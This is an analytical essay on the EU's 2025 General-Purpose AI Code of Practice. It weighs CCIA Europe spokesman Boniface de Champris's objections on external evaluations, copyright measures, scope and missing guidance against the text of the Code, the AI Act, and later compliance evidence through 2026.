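# Boniface de Champris on the EU's Final Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI, and Which Companies Signed It

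## What is the Code of Practice, and for whom does de Champris speak?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary set of commitments for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Gemini, can do a wide range of distinct tasks, and companies can build them into many products. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689). The European Commission, the EU's executive body, published the final Code on 10 July 2025.

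On the same day, the technology trade association CCIA Europe published a critical statement attributed to Boniface de Champris, then its Senior Policy Manager. He argued that the Code still placed a disproportionate burden on AI companies and that signatories would be worse off than non-signatories. The first claim compares the Code with the law it is meant to explain, and the second compares signing with not signing, so assessing them starts with what the law requires of a company that has not signed.

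### What the AI Act requires

The duties fall on the "provider", meaning the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official online copy of the provision as it stood in July 2026, lists four things that every provider of a GPAI model must do:

- keep up-to-date technical documentation of the model, covering its training, its testing and the results of its evaluation, and hand this over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises GPAI providers;
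- give companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- put in place a policy to comply with EU copyright law, which includes identifying and respecting any "rights reservation" (a rightsholder's statement that nobody may use its works for text and data mining, AI training included);
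- publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used to train the model, following a template from the AI Office.

Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and make its weights, architecture and usage information public, are exempt from the first two duties. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary.

A second layer of duties applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks that come with the most capable models. These risks have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of a model's reach or because of its actual or foreseeable effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Models are identified mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. According to the European Commission's questions and answers on the Code, the law presumes that a model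 has "high-impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in total. The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

Their providers must notify the AI Office of such a model. *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists four further duties. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and its physical infrastructure with an "adequate level" of cybersecurity.

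These obligations are not very specific. Article 55 does not say how many days "undue delay" allows, or which attackers a company's security has to withstand. In a briefing on the Code, the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) describes them as high-level obligations that companies may meet by different technical means, with the Code as guidance on how to do so. The Code is supposed to supply the missing detail, and most of the argument about it concerns whether it does that or goes beyond the obligations themselves.

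### The Code's legal standing

The legal basis for the code is Article 56 of the AI Act, under which the AI Office encourages and facilitates the drafting of codes of practice. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting. According to the European Commission's press release, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), over 1,000 stakeholders gave input, including model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups. The Commission's later questions and answers put the number at over 1,400 participants, and mention more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops. Industry had a role in the process from the start. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 56*, the AI Office may invite all GPAI providers to participate in drawing up a code, whereas civil society and academia "may support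 the process".

The finished Code still needed an official judgment that it covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission concluded that it did in an opinion published on 1 August 2025, as CADE reported in *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board, which is made up of representatives from the member states, also confirmed that the Code was adequate.

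Signing the Code gives a company a recognised way to show the Commission that it complies with the Act. Providers may rely on an approved code for this until there is a harmonised standard, which is a European technical standard adopted at the Commission's request. A provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. The Act attaches no such presumption to a code of practice, so the Commission can still find that a signatory broke the law.

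The European Commission offers companies practical benefits for signing. In its guidance on signing, it commits to focusing its enforcement on whether signatories adhere to the Code, and says they will benefit from increased trust. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, it also promises them a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty than if they proved compliance in another way.

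A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Articles 53 and 55 as one that does. It must show "alternative adequate means of compliance" and submit them to the Commission for assessment. According to the guidance on signing, it will have to report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis that compares them with the measures in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models, since the AI Office will know less about what the company is doing. So the Code is likely to serve as a reference point even for companies that reject it. The practical burden depends largely on how often the AI Office makes these requests.

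Signing the Code is a fairly loose commitment in form. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. A provider can opt out of a chapter, but then loses the Code's help in demonstrating compliance on that subject. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and current signatories will be invited to sign any updated version. The Commission maintains that the Code creates no obligations beyond those in the Act, but CCIA Europe disputes this.

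### The three chapters

The Code has three separately authored chapters, each tied to particular duties in the Act. *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025), a guide by the law firm Freshfields, explains the chapters measure by measure.

The Transparency chapter concerns all GPAI providers and covers the two documentation duties in Article 53. Its main part is a Model Documentation Form, which lists what a provider should record about a model (its properties, licences, intended uses, training process, data, computing resources and energy consumption) and who is entitled to see each item. Signatories must record the information but need not use the form. They keep the documentation for ten years after the model reaches the market. If a company building on the model shows that it needs more information, signatories normally have 14 days to supply it.

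The Copyright chapter also concerns all GPAI providers. It turns the single duty to have a copyright policy into five measures:

1. write one policy document covering all the provider's GPAI models on the EU market, and keep it current;
2. collect only lawfully accessible content from the web, without circumventing paywalls and similar barriers, and stay away from sites that courts or public authorities have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers;
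3. respect machine-readable rights reservations, including robots.txt, the file in which a website tells automated crawlers which pages they may visit;
4. take technical steps to reduce the risk that a model reproduces protected works in its output;
5. name a contact point for rightsholders and handle their complaints.

The Safety and Security chapter applies only to the few providers whose models carry systemic risk. It is the most demanding of the three chapters, with ten commitments. A signatory first writes a safety and security framework that states when it will test for risks and what level of risk it will accept. For each model, it then identifies the systemic risks, gathers evidence on them through evaluations and other research, and decides whether they fall within its limits. If they do not, it has to add safeguards and reassess the model before proceeding. It also has to secure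 the model against theft and unauthorised access. Before placing the model on the market, it sends the AI Office a Model Report that describes the risks, the safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. After release, it keeps monitoring the model and must make an initial report of any serious incident within 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the type of harm. The remaining commitments cover internal responsibilities and record-keeping.

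No chapter covers the fourth duty in Article 53, the public summary of training content. The AI Office issued a separate form for that summary, the Template, and Clifford Chance's *EU AI Act* (2025) points out that providers must use it. This obligation applies to every GPAI provider, whether or not it has signed the Code. A third document, the Guidelines, sets out the Commission's non-binding view of who counts as a provider and which duties apply.

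### Dates and fines

The Act required the Code to be ready by 2 May 2025. The final text came almost ten weeks after that date, and the two companion documents came later.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2024 | The AI Office launches the drafting process |
| November 2024 | First draft |
| December 2024 | Second draft |
| March 2025 | Third draft |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline for the Code passes |
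| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final Code; CCIA Europe responds the same day |
| 18 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Guidelines |
| 24 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the Template |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission publishes its opinion that the Code is adequate |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties start to apply to providers placing GPAI models on the market |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
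| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 must comply |

For the first year, the duties were law but the Commission could not enforce them. From August 2026 it could investigate, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares (2026) described in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The law firm Wilson Sonsini explains in *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) that the Commission can demand documents and obtain access to a model to evaluate it. These powers cover any company that offers a GPAI model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Stan (2026) noted in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. This matters because most of the largest providers are American.

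The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage sets the maximum for any provider with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules, supplies misleading information, refuses access to a model or ignores an order to correct a problem. It must first send the provider its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When setting the amount, the Commission must take account of commitments made in a code of practice, so the Act itself gives signatories one advantage.

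### De Champris and CCIA Europe

De Champris speaks on AI policy for the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). He was its Senior Policy Manager when the Code came out, and by May 2026 he had become AI Policy Lead and led the association's advocacy on AI, according to his CCIA staff page, *Boniface de Champris*.

The association is a not-for-profit body founded in 1972, with its main office in Washington. CCIA says it advocates for policies that promote the collective interests of its members' industries. Stieffatre's report for the Brussels news service Agence Europe, *Following publication of code of practice on AI models*, describes the members as large, mainly American digital companies, including Amazon, Apple, Meta and Google. Some of these companies develop general-purpose models, so the association was commenting on rules that its own members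 would have to follow.

CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) is a press statement of five short paragraphs that the association says "can be attributed to" de Champris. It presents the organisation's position and is not a personal essay or a piece of research. It names particular measures in the Code to which the association objects, but it does not estimate the cost of compliance or compare the Code with the Act article by article. The statement did not commit individual members, who had to decide for themselves whether to sign. Stieffatre reported that Meta and Google were both still studying the Code a day after it was published.

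The Business Software Alliance, which represents companies including Microsoft and Adobe, was less critical. It welcomed the final version's protection of trade secrets and thought this version better aligned with the scope of the Act, but it too wanted the timetable for implementing the commitments adjusted.

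## What does de Champris say is wrong with the final Code, and does the text bear it out?

De Champris made three objections to the text of the Code, apart from his complaints about missing guidelines and a disadvantage for signatories. He called the safety and security measures overly prescriptive, citing external evaluations. He said the copyright section had got worse. He also said that key measures went beyond the scope lawmakers had agreed for the AI Act.

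### External evaluations and the safety chapter

Alongside the first objection, de Champris accepted in CCIA Europe's statement that the safety and security measures had been "streamlined for greater clarity". The third draft contained 16 safety commitments, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), and the final text has ten. *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Paul, Weiss, also describes the section as significantly reduced and based more on principles and outcomes, which suggests that the drafters did more than merge commitments.

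External evaluation means that assessors independent of the provider test its model. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires a full risk assessment before a signatory releases a model with systemic risk that is clearly more capable than anything it has sold before. The assessment must cover at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents, loss of human control over the model, large-scale cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. Both the company and qualified independent evaluators must evaluate the model. The independent evaluators may not depend on the company financially, operationally or through its management.

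There are two exemptions:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through the full assessment. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must know of no other difference that would.
- The company searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and found none. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

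The company in this example could not use the first exemption, because its model is clearly more capable than the earlier ones. A smaller version of a model that had already passed the assessment might well qualify. Under the second exemption, a shortage of evaluators does not by itself block a release.

If the company finds evaluators, it has to give them adequate access, information, time and computing resources. Depending on the test, they may need access to the model's internal activations, its written reasoning, and a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company then sends the AI Office any available reports from the evaluators, explains why it chose them, and says whether and how their input affected its decision to proceed. If it used no outside evaluators, it has to justify the exemption.

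After release, the signatory must also give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. The exemption for similarly safe models also applies after release, but the one for a failed search does not.

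Article 55 of the AI Act does not specify who must carry out the model evaluations it requires. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers to internal or independent external testing, as appropriate. Recitals guide interpretation but do not create duties. A provider that has not signed the Code can therefore argue that rigorous internal testing satisfies Article 55.

The Code's rule on testing before release specifies an existing duty, but it also tightens that duty by turning an option in the recital into the default. The rule on free access after release comes closer to a new duty. Recital 114 mentions post-market monitoring, but neither it nor Article 55 requires a company to give outsiders access to a version with few safeguards, or to limit how long it can delay their findings.

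De Champris's example is reasonable, but it does not show that the whole chapter is overly prescriptive. Some requirements are exact. A company must give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and it normally has to update the report on its most capable models every six months. But on the central question of how much risk is acceptable, each signatory sets and justifies its own criteria, and risk estimates can be qualitative. Paul, Weiss criticised the final text for giving too little detail on what a company's risk framework should contain.

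Without a cost estimate, it is harder to judge whether the external evaluations are disproportionate. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already using external evaluations in their risk assessments before release. But outside evaluators often received only limited access, and the Code gives them more generous terms. The extra burden will depend heavily on what the AI Office accepts as "adequate" access and an "adequate" number of evaluators.

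### The three copyright measures

On copyright, de Champris complained of "new disproportionate measures outside the Act's remit". He named complaint handling, requirements for search engines, and vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms. These carry different weight in the final text by Peukert and Castets-Renard (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Copyright Chapter*:

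| Measure | What signatories commit to | What the Code only encourages |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint handling | Name a contact point, accept electronic complaints and act on them within a reasonable time | Nothing further |
| Search engines | Nothing | Ensure that an opt-out from AI training does not directly harm the indexing of a site |
| Opt-out methods | Follow robots.txt and other machine-readable opt-outs that meet certain conditions | Help develop new standards and protocols |

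The complaints measure was not new in the final Code. Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* describes how the third draft narrowed an existing complaints commitment, and Paul, Weiss list complaints among the points on which the final copyright chapter is consistent with that draft. The measure is also limited. Rightsholders can complain that a signatory has broken its commitments under the chapter, but the signatory need not act on complaints that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat one it has already answered. De Champris's argument that the measure exceeds the Code's remit is stronger, because Article 53 requires a copyright policy but does not mention a complaints procedure, so a company could plausibly comply without one.

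The search-engine clause concerns companies that both train AI models and run a search engine, such as Google. A news publisher might want to keep its articles out of AI training but fear that blocking the crawler would also make them harder to find in search results. The clause is meant to prevent that. Of the three measures, it has the weakest connection to the Act, since a site's place in a search index has little to do with whether a model's provider respects copyright. But de Champris called it a "requirement", while the Code only encourages it, so a signatory can ignore the clause without breaking a commitment.

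The complaint about opt-out mechanisms is partly right. The final text requires signatories to respect protocols adopted by standards organisations, as well as others that are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and generally agreed through discussions that the EU will facilitate. Nobody could know in July 2025 which protocols would emerge from those discussions. The law firm Paul, Weiss saw the same problem and doubted that complying with every such protocol would be technically possible.

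The process was not new either. COMMUNIA's *3rd draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), a response from a group that campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, quotes nearly the same wording from the March draft. The important difference is that the March draft required signatories to make only "best efforts" to comply with these protocols, and the final version removed that qualification. Joining the talks on future standards remains voluntary.

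The drafters made the same kind of change elsewhere. According to Freshfields' *The final General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, unqualified commitments replaced "best efforts" throughout the chapter. Paul, Weiss found firmer wording on infringing websites and on safeguards against copied output, and a wider ban on circumventing technical protections. But the drafters dropped one requirement, that signatories look into the origins of data obtained by means other than web crawling.

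The copyright chapter became stricter overall, as de Champris said, but mainly through firmer wording. At least two of the three measures he presented as new were already in the third draft.

Stricter wording does not necessarily leave a company worse off legally, either. Slaughter and May pointed out that EU copyright law already makes respect for valid opt-outs an absolute requirement for text and data mining. A company that trained a model in the EU and made only its "best efforts" could have followed the third draft and still infringed copyright. The final wording makes it somewhat less likely that a company would mistake following the Code for complying with copyright law.

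### Does the Code go beyond the Act?

The broadest objection was that key measures exceeded the Act's "agreed scope and objectives". The European Commission denies this in its questions and answers, where it says the Code helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones, extending existing ones, or imposing additional burdens". In a statement published by the Future of Life Institute, the drafters of the safety chapter made the more modest claim that it "specifies a way of complying" with some of the Act's obligations.

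The Commission's answer is correct about legal duties, since signing is voluntary, but too strong as a description of the work involved. A fairer test is whether a company could satisfy the Act without taking a given measure. It could not ignore valid opt-outs, because Article 53 requires providers to identify and respect them. It could probably do without a complaints procedure, and it might be able to do without external evaluators if it could persuade the AI Office that its internal testing was good enough. In those two cases, a signatory promises something that the Act does not spell out. Paul, Weiss likewise warned that companies would have to weigh the risk of commitments that "may go beyond the text of the AI Act itself".

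Whether that makes the measures illegitimate depends on what a code of practice is for. De Champris said it was meant to clarify how to comply, which suggests it should stay close to the Act's text. COMMUNIA read Article 56 more broadly and argued that a code could add public disclosure commitments as long as they contributed to the proper application of the Act.

The narrow view is hard to apply because the Act's duties are so general that any useful guidance will include steps the law does not mention, such as a suggested length of time for an evaluation. The scope objection is therefore more convincing when a measure serves a different purpose from the article behind it than when it only adds detail. Of the measures de Champris named, the search-engine clause is the best example of a difference in purpose, and it is optional.

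### Which objections survived from the earlier drafts

Some of these complaints were more than six months old by July 2025. The table lists what de Champris or his association publicly criticised in each version.

| Subject | Second draft (December 2024) | Third draft (March 2025) | Final Code (July 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | Yes | Yes | No |
| Security of the models | Yes | No | No |
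| Transparency duties | No | Yes | No |
| External assessment | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copyright | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In CCIA Europe's *EU’s GPAI Code* (2024), de Champris warned that the second draft would jeopardise trade secrets and that some measures would "directly threaten the safety and security of AI models". The association added that EU lawmakers had already rejected both mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment of smaller and larger developers when they negotiated the Act.

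He was slightly more positive about the third draft, seeing "limited progress". But he told Euronews that its copyright and transparency obligations would threaten trade secrets and that its external risk assessments were burdensome (Kroet, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*). In the same report, another industry group, DOT Europe, objected that the Act does not require third-party assessment both before and after release.

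In May 2025 CCIA Europe and nine other business associations asked for a simpler and less prescriptive final text in a statement, EuroISPA's *Putting Simplification into Action*. Their complaints included mandatory third-party involvement in risk assessments, complex notification and reporting requirements, copyright measures outside the Act's scope, and unclear effects on companies that build on the models.

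The final Code largely met the objection about trade secrets. Paul, Weiss note that, unlike in earlier versions, all disclosure requirements in the Transparency chapter are subject to the protection of intellectual property and trade secrets. In the safety chapter, evaluators who need confidential information must agree to protect it, and companies can remove sensitive commercial details from the summaries they publish. The AI Office still receives the full reports, redacted only where national security law requires it.

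To keep models secure, the chapter also requires evaluators to have their own information security protocols and companies to take account of the risks of deeper access. De Champris mentions neither trade secrets nor model security in his July statement, which suggests that these changes went far enough for him, or at least that he now had higher priorities.

External assessment is the clearest case where the drafters heard an objection and did not accept it. The first draft, from November 2024, called for independent expert testing before release, according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. That requirement survived every round of consultation, though the final version has the exemptions described above. The final Code also kept special treatment for smaller companies, which can submit less detailed reports and ask the AI Office for help with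 external evaluations.

### Critics who thought the Code was too weak

Some of the politicians who had negotiated the AI Act objected from the other side. In March 2025 Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025) wrote to the Commission about the third draft. The signatories included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament as rapporteur, Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states in the negotiations, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament (MEP). ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of big tech* (2025) quotes them accusing the drafters of "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the agreed law through a code. Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, told Fortune (2025) that the drafters looked forward to further discussions as they wrote the final version.

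Fundamental rights were also disputed. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe told Euronews that the third draft made it optional for companies to consider and mitigate the most serious risks to those rights. The final text requires signatories to consider such risks when they look for systemic risks. But fundamental rights are not listed separately among the four risks that every signatory must assess, so a company still has some freedom to decide that a particular threat to them is not systemic.

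The day before the final Code came out, a cross-party group of MEPs sent written questions to the Commission. *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that they criticised the "last-minute removal" of public transparency measures and the weakening of provisions on risk assessment and mitigation. The group included Benifei and Voss, according to Andrews in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The MEPs also complained that the Commission had not consulted Parliament on the changes, although most providers had reportedly received the full final draft.

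The Code's text gives this criticism some support. Signatories must publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. That leaves a company considerable room to decide that publication is unnecessary.

Benifei's position was less hostile than the letter alone suggests. He told Andrews that lawmakers had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and that model providers had "obtained important concessions" and so had no excuse not to uphold the Code. On 16 July he and Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, called the Code a "compromise that retains core protections", according to MLex's *Leading EU lawmakers give blessing to AI Act’s code of practice* (2025). They urged all providers to sign and implement it in full, as CADE's *European Parliament working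 group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation* (2025) reported.

Rightsholders had been harsher about the third draft. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, told Euronews that the draft raised serious questions about "whether no code is better than this code". He argued that a promise of "best efforts" was not enough because copyright law requires that access to the material actually be lawful.

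COMMUNIA welcomed several changes that protected users' rights, but objected to the removal of the second draft's requirement that companies publish a summary of their copyright policy. The final Code still only encourages them to do so. COMMUNIA (2025) later said that the final Code had dropped all public disclosure commitments. This overstates the case, because signatories must publish information about their web crawlers and how these respond to opt-outs. The final wording is firmer here than the third draft, which gave publication only as an example of how to inform rightsholders.

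Both sides objected to the same text partly because they compared it with different things. De Champris compared it with the minimum that the Act spells out, so he saw an external evaluator or a complaints procedure as an addition. The MEPs compared it with earlier drafts and with what they believed they had negotiated, so they noticed what was missing. Rightsholders compared it with copyright law, which is stricter than any of these.

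The drafters also cut back the safety chapter while making the copyright chapter firmer. They removed its "best efforts" wording, which Gammeltoft had called inadequate, and this made the chapter more demanding for the companies de Champris represents.

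## Did the missing guidance arrive, and did companies have enough time?

De Champris complained on 10 July 2025 that key parts of the framework for GPAI models were "still missing to this day", such as the guidelines that were supposed to accompany the Code and explain how the AI Office would apply the rules. In CCIA Europe's statement, he said companies were "left in the dark" and needed a fair amount of time to comply.

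He was right about the missing documents. The Commission published the Guidelines eight days later and the Template six days after that. The duties applied from 2 August, so companies had 15 days to prepare with the Guidelines and nine with the Template. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), so it had two weeks to write a public summary using the final Template. Models already on the market had until August 2027, so the short notice mainly hurt companies about to release new ones.

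Companies had some idea of what was coming, because the Commission had consulted on the Guidelines in April and May 2025 and on the Template in summer 2024. But important details changed late. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* points out that the final threshold for counting as a GPAI model was ten times higher than first proposed. A company whose model fell between the two thresholds could have spent June preparing for duties that didn't apply to it.

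### What the Guidelines settle

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission reads the Act and will enforce it, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The Act describes a GPAI model in general terms, without a numerical threshold. Under the Guidelines, a model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or create images or video from a text prompt. Training a model with a billion parameters (the values a model adjusts as it learns) on a large amount of data takes roughly 10^23 operations. A model that can only transcribe speech is too narrow to qualify, even if it was trained with 10^24 operations. An unusually versatile model can still count if it falls below the threshold.

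The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 operations, and the Guidelines explain how to count them. Companies must include the computation used to generate private synthetic training data, even for samples they discarded. They can leave out model evaluations and exploratory research. Their estimate is allowed to be off by up to 30%.

A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross this threshold, even if training has not begun. It may argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. Pointing to safeguards is not enough, because the Commission treats them as a way to manage the risk, not as evidence that there is none.

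The Guidelines also narrow the open-source exemption. The licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model free of charge. Research-only licences don't qualify, nor do licences that require a separate agreement once a product has more than a certain number of users. The licence can include proportionate safety restrictions. A company can sell optional support, but it loses the exemption if it charges for access to the model or, in most cases, requires personal data in exchange for access.

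### When does a modified model make a company a provider?

Many companies adapt somebody else's model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on their own data. The Commission treats such a company as a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

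Suppose a company fine-tunes a model that was trained with 3×10^24 operations, using another 10^23 operations to do so. The company would normally become a provider at a third of the original figure, which is 10^24, so it has used only a tenth of that amount.

The answer changes if the company does not know how much computation went into the original and cannot estimate it. The Guidelines then replace the missing figure with one of the general thresholds:

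| What the company knows about the original | Threshold for the modification | Does 10^23 exceed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with 3×10^24 operations | 10^24 | No |
| Computation unknown, no systemic risk | About 3.3×10^22 | Yes |
| Computation unknown, systemic risk | About 3.3×10^24 | No |

So the same fine-tuning job could make the company a provider just because the original developer kept its figures private. Oddly, the company would be less likely to become a provider if it fine-tuned a more powerful model with systemic risk, because the fallback threshold for those models is a hundred times higher. These tests are indicative, so a company in the second row could still argue that its changes were minor.

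For a model without systemic risk, the new provider has to document only its own modification, and its copyright policy and training summary cover only the data it added. A company that crosses the threshold with a systemic-risk model takes on all the safety duties. The Commission thought few modifications would cross the threshold in 2025.

The Guidelines are less clear about companies that update their own models. They treat everything a provider does after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle. Clifford Chance thought this supported the argument that a model released before August 2025 keeps its 2027 deadline after later updates, but considered the answer incomplete.

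### What does the Template make public?

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form's three parts. The second, on data sources, takes up most of the form.

| Part of the form | What the provider must publish |
|---|---|
| 1. General information | The provider, the model and its release date; the types of data, their languages and approximate size; the latest date of collection |
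| 2. Public datasets | Names of large datasets and a general description of the others |
| 2. Private datasets | Whether it licensed data from rightsholders, and of what type; names of other private datasets if publicly known, otherwise a description |
| 2. Web crawling | The crawlers, their behaviour and the collection period; the kinds of site; the top 10% of domain names by amount of content |
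| 2. User data | Whether it trained on users' interactions with the model or its other services, and which services |
| 2. Synthetic and other data | The AI models that generated training data, and a description of any remaining sources |
| 3. Data processing | How it respected opt-outs and removed illegal content |

A public dataset is "large" if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of that type used in training. Smaller companies have to list only the top 5% of domains or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower.

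De Champris had warned that earlier drafts of the Code threatened trade secrets. The Template addresses the same problem by requiring less detail where the information is more sensitive. Companies do not have to name the publishers they have licensing deals with, since those publishers already know about the arrangement. They report the size of their data in three very broad ranges and can keep the exact mix secret. For text, the highest range is anything above 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Companies also do not have to list individual works. If a website is missing from the published list, the Commission recommends but does not require that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they used its content.

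The list of domains is probably the most revealing part of the form, but its instructions were unclear. Six days after the duties began, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* that there was uncertainty over whether the 10% applied to each type of content or to all of it together. It was also unclear how companies should measure the amount of content. Companies therefore had good reason to want more guidance on the list even after the Template came out.

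### The argument for a pause

On 26 June 2025, before the final Code appeared, CCIA Europe called on EU leaders meeting in Brussels to "stop the clock" on the AI Act until all the missing elements were in place. De Champris said the Commission should be told to "pause and simplify". The association warned that a rushed start could endanger the €3.4 trillion it said the Commission expected AI to add to the EU economy by 2030, but it did not estimate how much of that a delay would protect.

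A group of European companies was more specific, asking for a two-year delay in an open letter. The Commission refused to grant a delay, according to King & Spalding's *No ‘Stop the Clock’ For the EU AI Act* (2025), an alert for the law firm's clients. Consumer and privacy groups also opposed one.

There was a reasonable case for some delay, because it is hard to prepare a document properly when the mandatory form for it is nine days old. But the missing GPAI documents justified a much shorter pause than two years. By CCIA Europe's own test, the main elements for these models were in place by the start of August 2025, so the remaining question was how much time companies should fairly have to adapt. A pause would also have delayed the training summaries, which the Commission designed partly to help rightsholders, consumers and people whose personal data ends up in a model.

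Companies did get time to adapt, though in a different form, because enforcement began just over a year after the two documents came out. The Commission invited companies that expected difficulties to tell the AI Office how and when they would comply. It promised particular consideration for companies releasing their first model with systemic risk, and said its enforcement would take into account that the market for external evaluators was still developing. Companies did not have to retrain older models to undo past actions if this was impossible or disproportionately difficult.

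The duties already applied during this period, so it was less than a legal grace period. Some deadlines were also short. A company already training a model with systemic risk for later release had to notify the Commission within two weeks of 2 August 2025. But the Guidelines direct fines at providers that are "not fully compliant" on 2 August 2026, which suggests that companies faced little risk of a fine if they complied by then. I think they had about a year for most practical purposes.

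### What happened during that year

The training summaries offer the best public evidence of how companies used the time, because anyone can check whether they exist. By December 2025, Open Future had found no meaningful summaries for GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 or Mistral's 3-series models. It said OpenAI and Google had published only very brief descriptions of their data. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found five summaries by 12 January 2026, none from the major providers.

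The number of public summaries rose as enforcement approached. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, where two of these researchers work, had found 39 by 7 August 2026 (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Its tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, later reached 80, with another 46 models that the lab thought needed a summary but did not appear to have one. These are the lab's own judgements, and it found many summaries hard to locate, so it may have missed some. Companies also released more models over the period. Still, if the nine days' notice had been the main obstacle, more of the large providers should have published something by January.

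Lack of time is an even weaker explanation for what the later summaries leave out. In August 2026 the lab reported that no provider had named the websites it crawled. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) appeared more than 13 months after the Template. Its field for domain names lists categories such as academic repositories and government resources, but no domains.

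The form calls for a list of the top 10% of domains, although OpenAI could point to the Commission's explanatory notice, which describes a summary in "narrative form". Confusion over how to calculate the 10% does not explain leaving out the names altogether. The lab says, citing Euractiv, that the AI Office is investigating compliance with the summary requirement.

### The AI Omnibus

The campaign for a delay eventually succeeded for a different part of the Act. In May 2026 EU negotiators agreed on the AI Omnibus, which postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The rules now apply from December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and from August 2028 to systems built into products already covered by EU safety law. The GPAI duties stayed in place, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026 as planned.

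CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* welcomed the postponement as the "bare minimum", because the technical standards companies needed for the high-risk rules were still missing. The case for delaying these rules was stronger than the case for delaying the rules on GPAI models, whose main guidance had by then been available for more than nine months.

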